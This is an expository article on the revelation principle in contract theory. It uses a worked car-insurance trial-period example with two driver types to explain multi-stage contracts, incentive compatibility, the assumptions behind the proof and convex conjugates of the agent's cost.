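# The revelation principle and where it breaks down in multi-stage contracts with private types

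## Private types, contracts and stages

The revelation principle is a result in mechanism design, the branch of economics and game theory concerned with writing rules for people who know things the rule-writer does not. The Nobel Prize's *Mechanism design theory* describes the field as the study of which rules best attain a given goal, such as profit or social welfare. Roughly, the principle is that a designer who wants to use people's private information can do as well by asking for it and giving them reason to answer honestly as by using any more elaborate scheme. Contract theory applies the same tools to one party who hires, insures or regulates another. The problem is harder when the contract has several stages, because the other party can show or hide what he knows at each stage and need not give the same impression each time.

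A car insurer, for example, would like to charge careful drivers less but cannot tell from an application form who is careful, so it monitors the driver for a trial period and then sets the premium. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studies a programme of this kind at a large US insurer. New customers could plug a device into the car for up to six months to record mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking. The insurer used this record to calculate a score, which determined a discount or surcharge at renewal. Since the driver knows the trial will end, he can drive more carefully than usual while the device is in the car, get the discount, and then go back to his old habits.

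Drivers do this to some extent. Those who opted in were about 30% safer during the trial than after it, measured by insurance claims, once Jin and Vasserman had allowed for the trend among drivers without the device. They could not separate the effect of the discount from the effect of being watched. The scores were still informative, since a driver whose score was one standard deviation worse than average made 29% more claims in the next period.

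*The Role of Monitoring Effect in Risk Classification* reports a field experiment, run by an insurer with a car rental partner, in which the amount that drivers changed their behaviour on trial was correlated with the underlying habits the trial was meant to uncover. If everybody drove 30% better on trial, the insurer could correct for it, but an insurer who allows for the change and overlooks this correlation can more than double her rate of misclassification. Some drivers do keep their better habits. Penn Medicine's *Safe driving habits boosted by insurance plans* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which drivers received feedback for twelve weeks and up to $100 for safe driving, and were still driving more safely during six weeks of follow-up. Six weeks is short, however, and those drivers knew that someone was still collecting data. In any case, the theory requires only that some drivers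 could gain by driving better than usual during the trial.

### The parties and what they hide

The insurer is the *principal*, who designs and offers the contract, and the driver is the *agent*, who responds to it and holds private information. By convention the principal is "she" and the agent "he". In Arrow's *The Economics of Agency* (1984), the principal also sets a rule, before the agent acts, that bases his fee on what she will later observe.

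The driver's private information is his *type*, written θ, which measures how hard he finds it to drive safely, for example because of poor training or a physical limitation. A *mechanism* is a rule that maps messages or actions to outcomes and *payments*. The insurer's table that converts a trial score into a premium is a mechanism, and the cut in the premium is the payment.

She faces two difficulties. The first is *hidden information*, because the driver knows his type and she does not. The second is *hidden action*, because once the device is out of the car, she cannot see how carefully he drives. Economists usually call hidden information *adverse selection* and hidden action *moral hazard*. Both names come from insurance, and Arrow thought they fit only special cases. Moral hazard first referred to the way fire insurance makes owners less careful and can even tempt them to arson. Adverse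 selection referred to the tendency of bad risks to buy more cover than good risks when everyone pays the same premium. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, used the terms in the broader sense that is now standard, with adverse selection as the problem of getting people to share information honestly and moral hazard as the problem of getting them to carry out their part of a plan.

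*Commitment* is the principal's ability to bind herself now to what she will do later. An insurer with commitment can publish her table before the trial and has to honour it afterwards, even if she would then prefer a different one. Without commitment, the driver has to guess what she will do with his score.

### Two drivers and an incentive of 6

The formulas come from Dahleh, Horel and Niazi (2024), in *Mitigating Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Contracts with Non-Myopic Agents*, who use trial-period insurance as one of their examples. In a single stage the driver's payoff is

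ua − θφ(a).

Here a is his level of care, u is the *incentive*, or reward per unit of care, and φ(a) is the inconvenience of careful driving, such as longer journeys. His type θ scales that inconvenience, so care is more inconvenient for a driver with a higher θ. Let φ(a) = a²/2, so that each extra unit of care adds more inconvenience than the one before. Suppose there are two types, θ = 2 and θ = 3, and the first-stage incentive is u = 6. The insurer knows that both types exist, but not which one has just signed up.

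The example simplifies the real programme a good deal. The insurer in Jin and Vasserman's data gave a discount for joining, regardless of performance, and rewarded careful driving only at renewal, whereas the driver in the example also earns something for care during the trial.

An agent's *best response* is the action that gives him the highest payoff, given what the others do. If only the trial counted, the driver would choose a to maximise 6a − θa²/2. The slope is 6 − θa, which is zero at a = 6/θ. A driver with θ = 2 therefore chooses care level a = 3, and one with θ = 3 chooses a = 2. Their payoffs from each of these two levels are as follows.

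| | Care 2 | Care 3 |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 2 | 8 | 9 |
| θ = 3 | 6 | 4.5 |

An action chosen in this way, for the current stage alone, is a *myopic best response*. If the insurer could count on drivers to choose this way, she could learn each driver's θ from the trial by dividing the incentive by the care she saw, which gives 6/3 = 2 for one driver and 6/2 = 3 for the other. The table also shows that a driver with θ = 3 who takes care 3 to look like θ = 2 loses 1.5 in the trial.

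Suppose the insurer announces that anyone who shows care of 3 or more in the trial will face an incentive of 12 in the second stage, and that everyone else will stay at 6. At an incentive of 12, a driver with θ = 3 would choose care 12/3 = 4 and earn 12 × 4 − 3 × 8 = 24. At an incentive of 6, he earns 6. He will therefore show care of 3 in the trial, since he gives up 1.5 there and gains 18 afterwards.

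A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each party's choice is a best response to the choices of the others. Suppose every driver takes his myopic best response in the trial, and the insurer pays 12 after care of 3 because she believes that only drivers with θ = 2 will show it. These strategies are not an equilibrium, because a driver with θ = 3 gains 16.5 in total by changing his behaviour, which makes her belief wrong.

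### What "multi-stage" can mean

The phrase "multi-stage contract" covers at least four situations, and a theorem about one of them may be false in another.

In the example above, one agent with a fixed type acts repeatedly. The driver has θ = 3 when he signs, during the trial and after it, and only what the insurer has seen of him changes. Dahleh and colleagues also assume that the insurer commits to her second-stage schedule before the trial begins, and that she may be unable to see what the driver does after it ends.

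A driver's circumstances can also change. Between the trial and the renewal, he might take a job with a long night commute without the insurer knowing. He could not have reported this on the first day, however honest he was. Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, study settings like this, where private information arrives over time and the parties make decisions over many periods. Bergemann and Välimäki (2019), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, survey the field, including auctions with bidders whose types change and sequential screening, in which a customer typically signs up knowing only part of what he will want.

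A contract may also involve several agents who move in turn. Suppose two drivers share the car, one for the first half of the trial and the other for the second, and the insurer scores the car. The second driver has to consider what the first one did and what the insurer may have told him. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) studies games with several stages in which a mediator can send players private signals. In such games, unlike in the case of a lone driver, it can be unclear what a player should believe when he receives a signal that nobody's plan allowed for. The player might think that another player has departed from the plan or that the mediator has made a mistake, and it matters a great deal which of these explanations the theory permits.

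Finally, the principal may write a new contract at each stage, which is closer to how the US car insurance market works. Jin and Vasserman note that insurers there make no long-term commitment. Each policy period lasts six months, and the driver sees his renewal prices at the end of month five, then stays or leaves. The insurer can use whatever she learned in the trial, including against him, so a driver who foresees this has a reason to reveal less. *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2018) addresses this by treating how much the designer learns as part of the design.

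Real contracts mix these situations. For example, the driver's commute changes and the insurer reprices. Commitment can also be partial. The insurer in Jin and Vasserman's study had told customers that the discount would apply to later renewals, and it did persist. Regulators also require insurers to publish their pricing rules. Full commitment with a fixed type is best read as a benchmark that this market partly meets.

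### Consistent and inconsistent drivers

When the type is fixed, the insurer can check whether a driver's behaviour is *consistent*, meaning that he acts as the same type in every stage, or *inconsistent*, meaning that he acts as different types in different stages. Dahleh and colleagues express consistency as an equation, which in the example reduces to checking whether the incentive divided by the level of care is the same in every stage.

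Two drivers, Paul and Omar, both have θ = 3 and face the schedule that pays 12 after care of 3. Both take care 3 in the trial, so they look like θ = 2 and face an incentive of 12 afterwards. Paul then keeps imitating a driver with θ = 2 and chooses care 12/2 = 6, while Omar chooses care 4, the best level for his true type. The table compares them with a third driver with θ = 3 who never pretends to be another type.

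| Driver (true θ = 3) | Care in trial | Later incentive | Later care | Type shown, trial then later | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never pretends | 2 | 6 | 2 | 3, 3 | 12 |
| Paul | 3 | 12 | 6 | 2, 2 | 22.5 |
| Omar | 3 | 12 | 4 | 2, 3 | 28.5 |

Paul is lying as much as Omar is, but he is consistent because he imitates the same false type in both stages. Consistency means only that a driver's actions match one another, so an insurer who found that Paul's two stages matched would learn nothing about whether the type they matched was his own.

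No driver would voluntarily choose to be Paul, because keeping up the act leaves him 6 worse off. He would do it only if the insurer could see his later driving and punish a mismatch, or if the contract bound him in some other way. Whether such a rule stops the lie depends on the size of the incentive. With an incentive of 12, lying consistently is still better than never pretending. If care of 3 in the trial led to an incentive of only 7, Omar would get about 12.7, slightly more than the 12 he would get without pretending, but Paul would get about 10.6 and would do better not to pretend.

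Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) also study consistent lying. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, a leader learns about a follower by watching how he responds. In their example, a security agency can patrol only one of two conservation areas at a time, and a poacher picks one to attack. The poacher comes in two types, with different payoffs from a successful raid. Against the first type, the agency's best plan is to patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time, which leaves him with an expected payoff of 0. If he responds throughout as the other type would, the agency settles on an even split between the areas, his payoff rises to 1, and the agency's payoff against him falls from 1/2 to 0. This deception works because it is consistent. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (2026) makes a similar point about an agent who hides some of his possible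 actions. The principal must be unable to tell him apart from an honest agent who really has only the smaller set.

*Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* presents this as the limit of a long relationship, in which the principal has come to believe the false picture.

The driver who never pretends follows what Dahleh and colleagues call *truthful play*, which means that in each stage he takes the action that would be best for his true type if that stage were the only one. They prove that when θ can be any positive number, only a second-stage incentive that ignores the trial induces truthful play, which seems to be a problem for any insurer who hopes to learn from a trial.

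But truthful play is a requirement on the driver's actions, and he can report his type honestly without meeting it. The insurer could ask for his type on the first day and use his answer to set the incentives, the payments and the care she recommends in each stage. If he honestly answers "3", she might recommend more care in the trial than his myopic best response of 2, along with a payment that makes the extra care worthwhile for him. So an insurer who cannot get truthful play may still be able to get an honest report. The question is when she can replace the trial, the score and the later schedule with that one report at the start without losing anything.

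## The revelation principle: statement, proof and assumptions

In the trial alone, with an incentive of 6, a driver with θ = 2 chooses care 3 and collects 18, and one with θ = 3 chooses care 2 and collects 12. The insurer can get the same result by asking each driver to state his θ before the trial. A driver who answers "2" has to take care 3 and receives 18, and one who answers "3" has to take care 2 and receives 12. Both types do better by answering honestly. Net of inconvenience, a driver with θ = 2 gets 9 if he is honest and 8 if he lies, and one with θ = 3 gets 6 if he is honest and 4.5 if he lies.

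Each driver does best by answering honestly, because an answer only commits him to a level of care and a reward that he could have chosen before, with the same payoff. If a driver with θ = 3 did not want to take care 3 for a reward of 18 before he was asked anything, he does not want to now.

The insurer's question is a *direct mechanism*, a mechanism whose only message is a report of the type. A direct mechanism is *incentive compatible* if honest reporting is a best choice for every type. The *revelation principle* is the theorem that for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is an incentive-compatible direct mechanism that gives each type the same outcome as that equilibrium.

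### Two versions of the principle

The Nobel Prize committee traces the field to Leonid Hurwicz, who began it in 1960 and added the idea of incentive compatibility in 1972. It credits the first version of the revelation principle to the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who was working on voting. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) proved that every nontrivial voting system that leaves nothing to chance is open to strategic voting. Gibbard derived this from a more general result, that only trivial rules give every player a *dominant strategy* whatever the players' preferences are. A strategy is dominant if it is best for a player whatever the others do.

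Gibbard let voters send any messages they liked. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979) point out in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules* that this generality adds nothing if the aim is to find rules with dominant strategies. They prove that if every type of every agent has a dominant strategy in some mechanism, then some direct mechanism has the same outcomes and makes honesty a dominant strategy.

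Dominant strategies are rare, so most of contract theory uses a weaker notion. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, each agent knows his own type, assigns probabilities to the others' types, and chooses the message with the highest expected payoff given how the others' messages depend on their types. The revelation principle also holds for this notion, with honesty as a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the direct mechanism. Several economists, including Myerson (1977), found this version independently in the late 1970s. Myerson's discussion paper, *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem*, became a journal article in 1979.

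Dasgupta and colleagues connect the two versions by showing that honesty is a Bayesian equilibrium for all possible beliefs only if it is a dominant strategy. The possible beliefs include certainty about the others' types, so honesty has to be best against each combination of types separately.

### The proof

The proof starts with any mechanism, a rule g that turns the agents' messages into an outcome, and any equilibrium of that mechanism. Let s₁(θ₁) be agent 1's equilibrium message when his type is θ₁, and likewise for the others. The principal builds the direct mechanism as follows.

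1. She asks each agent, in private, for his type.
2. She works out the message that an agent of the reported type would have sent in the old mechanism. If he would have tossed a coin to choose between messages, she tosses it for him.
3. She applies the old rule to these messages and carries out the result. The new rule is therefore h(θ₁, …, θₙ) = g(s₁(θ₁), …, sₙ(θₙ)).

If everyone is honest, the outcome is the same as in the old mechanism by construction. We still have to check that honesty is a best choice. Suppose agent 1 has type θ₁ but reports θ₁′, while the others are honest. The principal then uses the message s₁(θ₁′) on his behalf. Agent 1 could have sent that message himself in the old mechanism. Since s₁ was his equilibrium strategy, that message would have done no better for him than s₁(θ₁), so he gains nothing by lying.

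In symbols, let v₁ be agent 1's payoff and let E be his expectation over the other agents' types. The old equilibrium means that, for every message m,

E v₁(g(s₁(θ₁), s₂(θ₂), …), θ₁) ≥ E v₁(g(m, s₂(θ₂), …), θ₁).

Put m = s₁(θ₁′) and replace g by h, and this becomes

E v₁(h(θ₁, θ₂, …), θ₁) ≥ E v₁(h(θ₁′, θ₂, …), θ₁),

which is the condition for honest reporting. For dominant strategies the argument is the same, except that the inequality holds for each possible set of messages from the others instead of on average. In Myerson's words, "nobody can gain by lying to himself".

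### The cheapest contract

The principle is useful because it narrows the search from all possible contracts to menus that make it optimal for drivers to answer truthfully. Suppose the insurer wants care 3 from drivers with θ = 2 and care 2 from drivers with θ = 3, as cheaply as possible, and any driver can refuse the contract and get 0. She needs to find only two payments, p₂ for the answer "2" and p₃ for the answer "3".

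A driver with θ = 3 has an inconvenience of 6 at care 2, so p₃ must be at least 6. A driver with θ = 2 has an inconvenience of 9 at care 3 and 4 at care 2. He is honest if p₂ − 9 is at least p₃ − 4, so p₂ must be at least p₃ + 5. The lowest payments are therefore p₂ = 11 and p₃ = 6. A driver with θ = 3 who answered "2" would get 11 − 13.5 = −2.5, so he is honest as well.

She pays 17 for the two drivers instead of 30. By the revelation principle, no scheme of trials, scores or negotiations can get the same care from both for less. The driver with θ = 2 still gains 2, because he could claim that his θ is 3. Economists call this gain an *information rent*.

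The same reasoning can show that a goal cannot be achieved. In an example from Myerson's lecture, a seller values an object at $0 or $80 and a buyer values it at $100 or $20, each with even odds. A mediator who asks for the values and sets the price halfway between them will not get honest answers, because a seller with value $0 expects $30 if he is honest and $45 if he claims $80.

Myerson then looks for the best honest plan that treats the two sides alike and never makes anyone trade at a loss. When one side is eager to trade and the other is reluctant, the object can change hands with probability at most 5/6, so overall they miss a trade that would have benefited both one time in twelve. Since every bargaining procedure has an honest equivalent, neither haggling nor sealed bids can do better.

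### Hidden actions

In these examples the principal can see what the agents do. Myerson (1982), in *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems*, extended the principle to agents who also take actions that she cannot see. In the set-up, as Forges, Koessler and Salamanca (2024) describe it in *Interacting mechanisms*, the principal can use any free process of communication, with as many rounds of questions and instructions as she likes, and can commit to her own decisions. In a direct mechanism, each agent secretly reports his type, and the principal then makes her decision and privately recommends an action to each agent. The mechanism is incentive compatible if there is an equilibrium in which every agent is honest, reporting his true type, and obedient, doing what she recommends.

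The proof simulates the agents' actions as well as their messages. The principal takes the reports, works out the possibly dishonest messages that the agents would have sent in the old mechanism, and runs that mechanism with them. She then works out the action that each agent would have taken, even if the old mechanism called for a different one, and recommends it. An agent who lies, disobeys or does both is following a plan that he could have followed in the old mechanism. The recommendation gives him no more information than the old mechanism did, so he cannot use it to find a better plan.

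Lying and disobedience have to be checked together as well as separately. Suppose the device is out of the car and the insurer cannot see how carefully anyone drives. She can still offer a bonus for a clean claims record that is worth, on average, a fixed amount per unit of care. A driver who answers "2" pays a fee of 15, gets an incentive of 12 per unit of care, and is told to take care of 6. A driver who answers "3" pays no fee, gets an incentive of 6 per unit, and is told to take care of 2. The payoffs for a driver with θ = 3 are as follows.

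| What he does (true θ = 3) | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Answers "3" and takes care 2 | 6 |
| Answers "3" and takes any other level of care | less than 6 |
| Answers "2" and takes care 6 | 3 |
| Answers "2" and takes care 4 | 9 |

He loses if he lies and then obeys, or if he is honest and then disobeys, but he gains 3 if he lies and then disobeys. The insurer can fix this by raising the fee to 18, which lowers his payoff from lying and disobeying to 6. A driver with θ = 2 still prefers to be honest, since he gets 18 from answering "2" and at most 9 from answering "3".

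Gan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agency*, write the general condition for one agent. Let x be the principal's decision, a the recommended action, V the agent's payoff and π(x, a; θ) the probability with which she chooses x and a after the report θ. Then for every true type θ and every report θ′,

Σ π(x, a; θ) V(x, a; θ) ≥ Σ π(x, a; θ′) maxᵇ V(x, b; θ),

where both sums run over all x and a. The left side is the payoff from honesty and obedience. The right side is the payoff from reporting θ′ and then taking whichever action b is best. When θ′ = θ, the condition rules out disobedience after an honest report.

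The maximum on the right does not depend on the probabilities the principal chooses, so the condition is linear in those probabilities. Her expected payoff is also linear in them. With finitely many types, decisions and actions, finding her best mechanism is therefore a *linear programme*, which computers solve routinely.

### From reports to price lists

The insurer can publish a price list instead of asking about θ. The list pays 11 for care 3, 6 for care 2 and nothing for any other level. Each driver will pick the line he would have got by reporting θ honestly.

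This works for any incentive-compatible direct mechanism with one agent whose action the principal can see. If two reports led to the same care but different payments, every type meant to make the lower-paid report would make the other one instead, and the mechanism would not be incentive compatible. So the payment can depend only on the care, and the principal can write it as a schedule T(a), with no payment for levels of care she does not want. Conversely, any schedule T(a) gives a direct mechanism in which she asks for the type and assigns the care that type would have chosen. Economists call this equivalence the *taxation principle*, after the income tax, where the government posts a schedule and each person chooses how much to earn.

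When care is hidden, the list contains contracts instead of levels of care. In the claims example, the driver would choose between an incentive of 12 with a fee of 18 and an incentive of 6 with no fee. Insurance customers make this kind of choice when they pick a deductible. With several agents, the principal usually cannot post the list in advance, because the terms for one agent depend on what the others report. In Myerson's example, the seller's price depends on the buyer's value.

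A principal who has to offer everyone the same terms can face a harder problem to solve. Gan and colleagues (2024) cite work on games in which one side commits first and the other side's type is hidden. In these games, finding the best single commitment against all types is *NP-hard*, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. Gan and colleagues give an efficient method for the version in which the agent reports his type and the principal can respond differently to each report.

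### What does not follow from the principle

Honesty is a best choice in the direct mechanism, but it may not be the only one. When the insurer pays 11 and 6, a driver with θ = 2 gets 2 from either answer. If he answers "3", the insurer gets less care than she planned for. With one agent, she can easily fix this by paying slightly more than 11, which makes honesty strictly better.

The problem is more serious with several agents. The direct mechanism keeps only the messages that some type sends in the chosen equilibrium, and the messages it drops may have been what ruled out bad equilibria. Dasgupta and colleagues construct an example in which two players have three messages each and every equilibrium in dominant strategies leads to an acceptable outcome. In the direct version, each player has two messages and can lie without ever losing by it. If both lie, the outcome is one the designer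 wanted to avoid. Dasgupta and colleagues do not find this very troubling, because indifferent people may well be honest and because the example depends on ties.

In *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies* (1993), Hammond warns that people often misread the principle as a sufficient condition for getting an outcome, when it is only a necessary one. He notes that the honest equilibrium is not always the most plausible, and cites a 1984 result by Demski and Sappington in which two agents who know about each other can move together to a dishonest equilibrium they both prefer. Eric Maskin's theory of *implementation* (1977) addresses this by requiring every equilibrium of a mechanism to be acceptable.

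The revelation principle does not supply a practical mechanism. To build the direct mechanism, the principal must know the equilibrium strategies of the original one, and in the Bayesian case these depend on the agents' beliefs about each other. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest she might publish historical frequencies so that everyone starts from the same beliefs, which is reasonable for car insurance but much less so for a one-off negotiation. Economists mostly use direct mechanisms for calculation. They find the best one and then, as the Nobel committee puts it, "translate back" to something more realistic, such as a price list.

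The agents may also lose privacy. Two types who behave alike in the old mechanism cannot be told apart, but in the direct mechanism each has to state his type. Myerson's theory addresses this with a trustworthy mediator who keeps the reports confidential. But if a driver minds disclosing his θ for its own sake, his payoff no longer depends only on the outcome, and the comparison in the proof no longer holds.

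### The assumptions and where the proof uses them

The principal's *commitment* matters when she applies the old rule to the reports, because by then she knows more than she did under the old mechanism. After a driver answers "2", the insurer knows that care 3 costs him only 9, and she would like to pay him 9 instead of 11. A driver who expects her to do so will answer "3" and keep his gain of 2.

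The proof also assumes that *reports are free and unrestricted*, because it treats a lie as a message that the agent could have sent in the old mechanism. Suppose the old mechanism required drivers to show a clean licence to get a discount. A driver without one could not send that message, so the old mechanism could be in equilibrium even if he would have liked to send it. If a bare report replaces the licence, he can falsely claim to have one. A similar problem arises if the old messages were costly. Imitating θ = 2 in the trial costs a driver with θ = 3 a payoff of 1.5, and the direct mechanism keeps this cost only because anyone who answers "2" also has to take care 3.

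The proof requires *one designer* because it assumes that an agent's message depends only on his type. If two insurers compete for the same driver, what he tells one may also depend on what the other has offered. In *Keeping the Agents in the Dark*, Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025) recount how Epstein and Peters (1999) restored a revelation principle with "universal mechanisms", in which agents can also report on the rival offers. Attar and colleagues show that these mechanisms miss some equilibria if principals can privately tell different agents different things about their own mechanisms. They prove a new version of the principle in which each agent reports his type and everything the other principals have told him.

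The principal must also be free to use *any outcome or payment rule*, because the proof constructs a new rule, h, that she has to be able to apply. If the law requires insurers to pay every driver the same rate per unit of care, the menu of 11 and 6 is illegal, since it pays one driver 11/3 per unit and the other 3. The only rate that produces care 3 and care 2 is 6, which raises the cost back to 30. The best direct mechanism is still a limit on what she can achieve, but she may not be able to reach it. The principle still holds under some restrictions. Gan and colleagues (2024) prove a version in which the principal's average decision for each type has to lie within a given convex set, such as a range between a minimum and a maximum.

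The agent must know all his private information when he reports, because the principal uses that one report to work out everything he would have done. If he learns something later, she cannot work out how he would have responded to it.

Finally, the *equilibrium must carry over to the direct mechanism* that simulates the original. Bayesian and dominant-strategy equilibria do, because each agent's strategy depends only on his own type. If the agents all know each other's types and play a Nash equilibrium, an agent's message may depend on everybody's type, and then a report of his own type is not enough to reproduce it. Dasgupta and colleagues give a three-person example in which an indirect mechanism achieves a goal that no direct mechanism can. They find a similar failure when agents prepare for the worst case and have more than one way of doing so.

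The revelation principle can also fail under stricter notions of equilibrium. *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium* requires sensible behaviour even off the equilibrium path, meaning in situations that arise only if someone deviates from the expected behaviour. Forges and colleagues give an example in which the principle fails for this kind of equilibrium when several agents take hidden actions. They show that it holds if every combination of types has some chance of occurring, or if the agents have no hidden actions.

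### Why one stage is usually enough

Textbooks usually state the principle for a single round of reports. The schedule that pays 12 after care of 3 in the trial illustrates why this version also covers many longer contracts. Like Omar, a driver with θ = 3 chooses care 3 and then care 4. A driver with θ = 2 chooses care 3 and then care 6, for a total payoff of 45.

In the direct version, each driver states his θ on the first day. Whatever he answers, the insurer asks for care 3 in the trial, pays 18 for it and sets the later incentive at 12. She recommends a later care of 6 to those who answered "2" and 4 to those who answered "3". A lie would change only the recommendation, which the driver is free to ignore, so he has no reason to lie. The driver with θ = 3 now reports honestly, but his behaviour is not truthful play. He still takes care 3 in the trial, because the insurer has asked him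 to.

The same holds for any number of stages. A strategy in a long contract is a complete plan for what the agent will do at each stage and after each thing he might observe. If he knows on the first day everything about himself that he will ever know, he can choose the plan then. He has no reason to change it later, because if he could gain by switching halfway, a plan that included the switch would have been better from the start. So he can report his type to the principal and let her work out the plan. The problem can then be treated as static, although the incentive constraints still have to cover every way of disobeying her, at one stage or several.

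Longer contracts cause difficulty when they violate one of the assumptions. If a driver's commute changes between the trial and the renewal, he does not know all his private information when he reports. If the insurer reprices at every renewal, she lacks commitment. When several agents act in turn, the equilibrium concept must include what each agent should believe after an unexpected message. This is the main difficulty in the multistage versions that Forges and Myerson published in 1986. If a contract requires the driver to behave like the type he reported, lying changes what he can do later, so reports are no longer unrestricted.

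With one driver, a fixed θ and a committed insurer, none of these problems arises, and the only assumption that could fail is that the insurer can use any rule. An insurer who insists on truthful play cannot use the direct version of the schedule above, in which a driver with θ = 3 takes care 3 in the trial. The result of Dahleh and colleagues therefore covers a narrower set of contracts than the revelation principle does.

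## Convex conjugates and the agent's best response

Testing the result of Dahleh and colleagues requires knowing what a driver of any type will do at any incentive, and how much he loses by doing something else. The examples so far have covered one cost, φ(a) = a²/2, and a few values of θ and u. The convex conjugate gives both the driver's best action and his loss from deviating for any cost.

Take a driver with θ = 1, whose payoff at care a is ua − φ(a). The *convex conjugate* of φ is the highest payoff he can reach at each incentive:

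φ*(u) = maxₐ [ua − φ(a)].

On a graph with care a on the horizontal axis, the reward ua is a straight line through the origin with slope u, and the cost φ(a) is a curve that bends upwards. The conjugate φ*(u) is the greatest height of the line above the curve, which occurs where the two are equally steep. To the left of that point, a little more care adds more reward than cost, and to the right it adds more cost than reward.

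With φ(a) = a²/2 and u = 3, the gap between the line and the curve is widest at a = 3, where the line reaches 9 and the curve reaches 4.5, so φ*(3) = 4.5. In general the gap is widest at a = u, which gives φ*(u) = u²/2. The conjugate does not always have the same form as the cost. For example, if φ(a) = a³/3, then φ*(u) = (2/3)u^(3/2).

Economists often use conjugates without calling them that. For example, *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) points out that a competitive firm's profit function is the conjugate of its cost function. The agent's incentive corresponds to the price of the firm's product, and the agent's care corresponds to the firm's output.

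### The best response for any type

The type enters through a small piece of algebra:

ua − θφ(a) = θ[(u/θ)a − φ(a)].

The bracket is the payoff of a driver with θ = 1 who faces an incentive of u/θ. So a driver with θ = 3 at an incentive of 6 takes the same care as a driver with θ = 1 at an incentive of 2, and his payoff is three times as large. For any θ, the best response a_θ(u) and the payoff from it are

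a_θ(u) = (φ′)⁻¹(u/θ) and θφ*(u/θ).

Here φ′ is the slope of the cost curve, and (φ′)⁻¹ gives the level of care at which the curve has a given slope. Dahleh and colleagues assume that φ is smooth and strictly convex, so that each extra bit of care costs more than the last, and that its slope takes every value the incentive might take. Each type therefore has exactly one best response.

The best response is also the slope of the conjugate, a_θ(u) = (φ*)′(u/θ). To see why, suppose the incentive of a driver with θ = 1 rises by a small amount ε. If he keeps his care at a, he earns εa more. Adjusting his care slightly would hardly change his payoff further, because a was already the best level. His best payoff therefore rises by about εa, so the slope is a.

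For φ(a) = a²/2, the formulas give care u/θ and a payoff of u²/(2θ), which matches the 9 and 6 that the two drivers got in the trial. For φ(a) = a³/3, care is √(u/θ), so doubling the incentive raises care by only 41%.

An insurer can infer a driver's type from a myopic best response as θ = u/φ′(a), but only if she knows φ. For example, a driver who takes care a = 2 at an incentive u = 12 has type θ = 6 if φ(a) = a²/2 and θ = 3 if φ(a) = a³/3.

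The formula can also be inverted to find the incentive that produces a given level of care. To get care a from a driver whose θ she knows, the insurer sets u = θφ′(a) and pays him ua = θaφ′(a) in total. Dahleh and colleagues use this to rewrite her problem as a choice of care, in which she maximises ρ(a) − θaφ′(a), where ρ(a) is the value of care a to her. If φ(a) = a²/2 and each unit of care is worth 24 to her, she maximises 24a − θa², which gives care 6 for θ = 2 and care 4 for θ = 3. The incentive is 12 in both cases, so knowing the type would not change the incentive she sets, and she has no reason to run a trial.

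Now suppose each extra unit of care is worth less to her than the last, with ρ(a) = 24a − a². She wants care of 4 from the driver with θ = 2, which takes an incentive of 8, and care of 3 from the driver with θ = 3, which takes an incentive of 9. The driver who finds care harder should get the higher incentive, the reverse of the schedule that pays 12 after care of 3. *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* (2025) studies a related question for menus of contracts. For convex costs, it gives an exact condition under which the best menu offers every type equally strong incentives, and an example in which the best menu does not.

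### What a wrong choice costs

Since φ*(u) is the highest payoff available at incentive u, it is at least as large as the payoff ua − φ(a) from any particular a. Rearranged, this is the *Fenchel–Young inequality*:

φ(a) + φ*(u) ≥ ua.

The two sides are equal exactly when a is a best response to u, that is, when u = φ′(a). Otherwise, their difference is the payoff a driver with θ = 1 loses by choosing a instead of a best response.

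For any θ, let a be the best response and let the driver choose â instead. His loss is

[ua − θφ(a)] − [uâ − θφ(â)].

Because u = θφ′(a), this equals

θ[φ(â) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(â − a)].

The expression in brackets is the *Bregman divergence* of φ between â and a, which is the height of the cost curve at â above its tangent at a. A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so the loss is never negative.

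For φ(a) = a²/2, the divergence is (â − a)²/2. A driver with θ = 2 therefore loses (â − a)², so he loses 1 by moving from care 3 to care 4. A driver with θ = 3 loses 1.5 by moving from care 2 to care 3 to imitate θ = 2 in the trial.

Dahleh and colleagues write the last factor of the divergence with the wrong sign, as (a − â). With that sign, the divergence between 2 and 3 would be −5.5 instead of 0.5, but a divergence cannot be negative when φ is convex, as they correctly note. Their proof uses the right expression, so the error does not affect the result.

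Small departures from the best response reduce the agent's payoff very little. A driver with θ = 3 who takes 0.1 more care than his best response loses 0.015, and a departure ten times as large loses him a hundred times as much. This will matter when a slightly better trial score can raise a later incentive. With other cost functions, the loss also depends on the direction of the departure. If φ(a) = a³/3 and the best care is 2, a driver with θ = 1 loses about 2.33 by moving up to 3 and about 1.67 by moving down to 1.

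An observer can use the same quantity to infer someone's preferences. She guesses them and calculates how much he would lose by his actual choice, compared with his best option, if the guess were right. A loss of zero means that the guess explains the choice. *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) uses this approach to learn an agent's objective from a series of choices, and *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026) builds statistical estimators on it. The method assumes that people choose what is best for them at the time, so it gives the wrong answer for a driver who is imitating another type.

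### When there are only a few actions

The conjugate does not require a smooth cost. Suppose the driver can take care 0, 1 or 2, with costs 0, 1 and 3. Then

φ*(u) = max(0, u − 1, 2u − 3).

For a driver with θ = 1, the payoffs are as follows.

| Incentive u | Care 0 | Care 1 | Care 2 | φ*(u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
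| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

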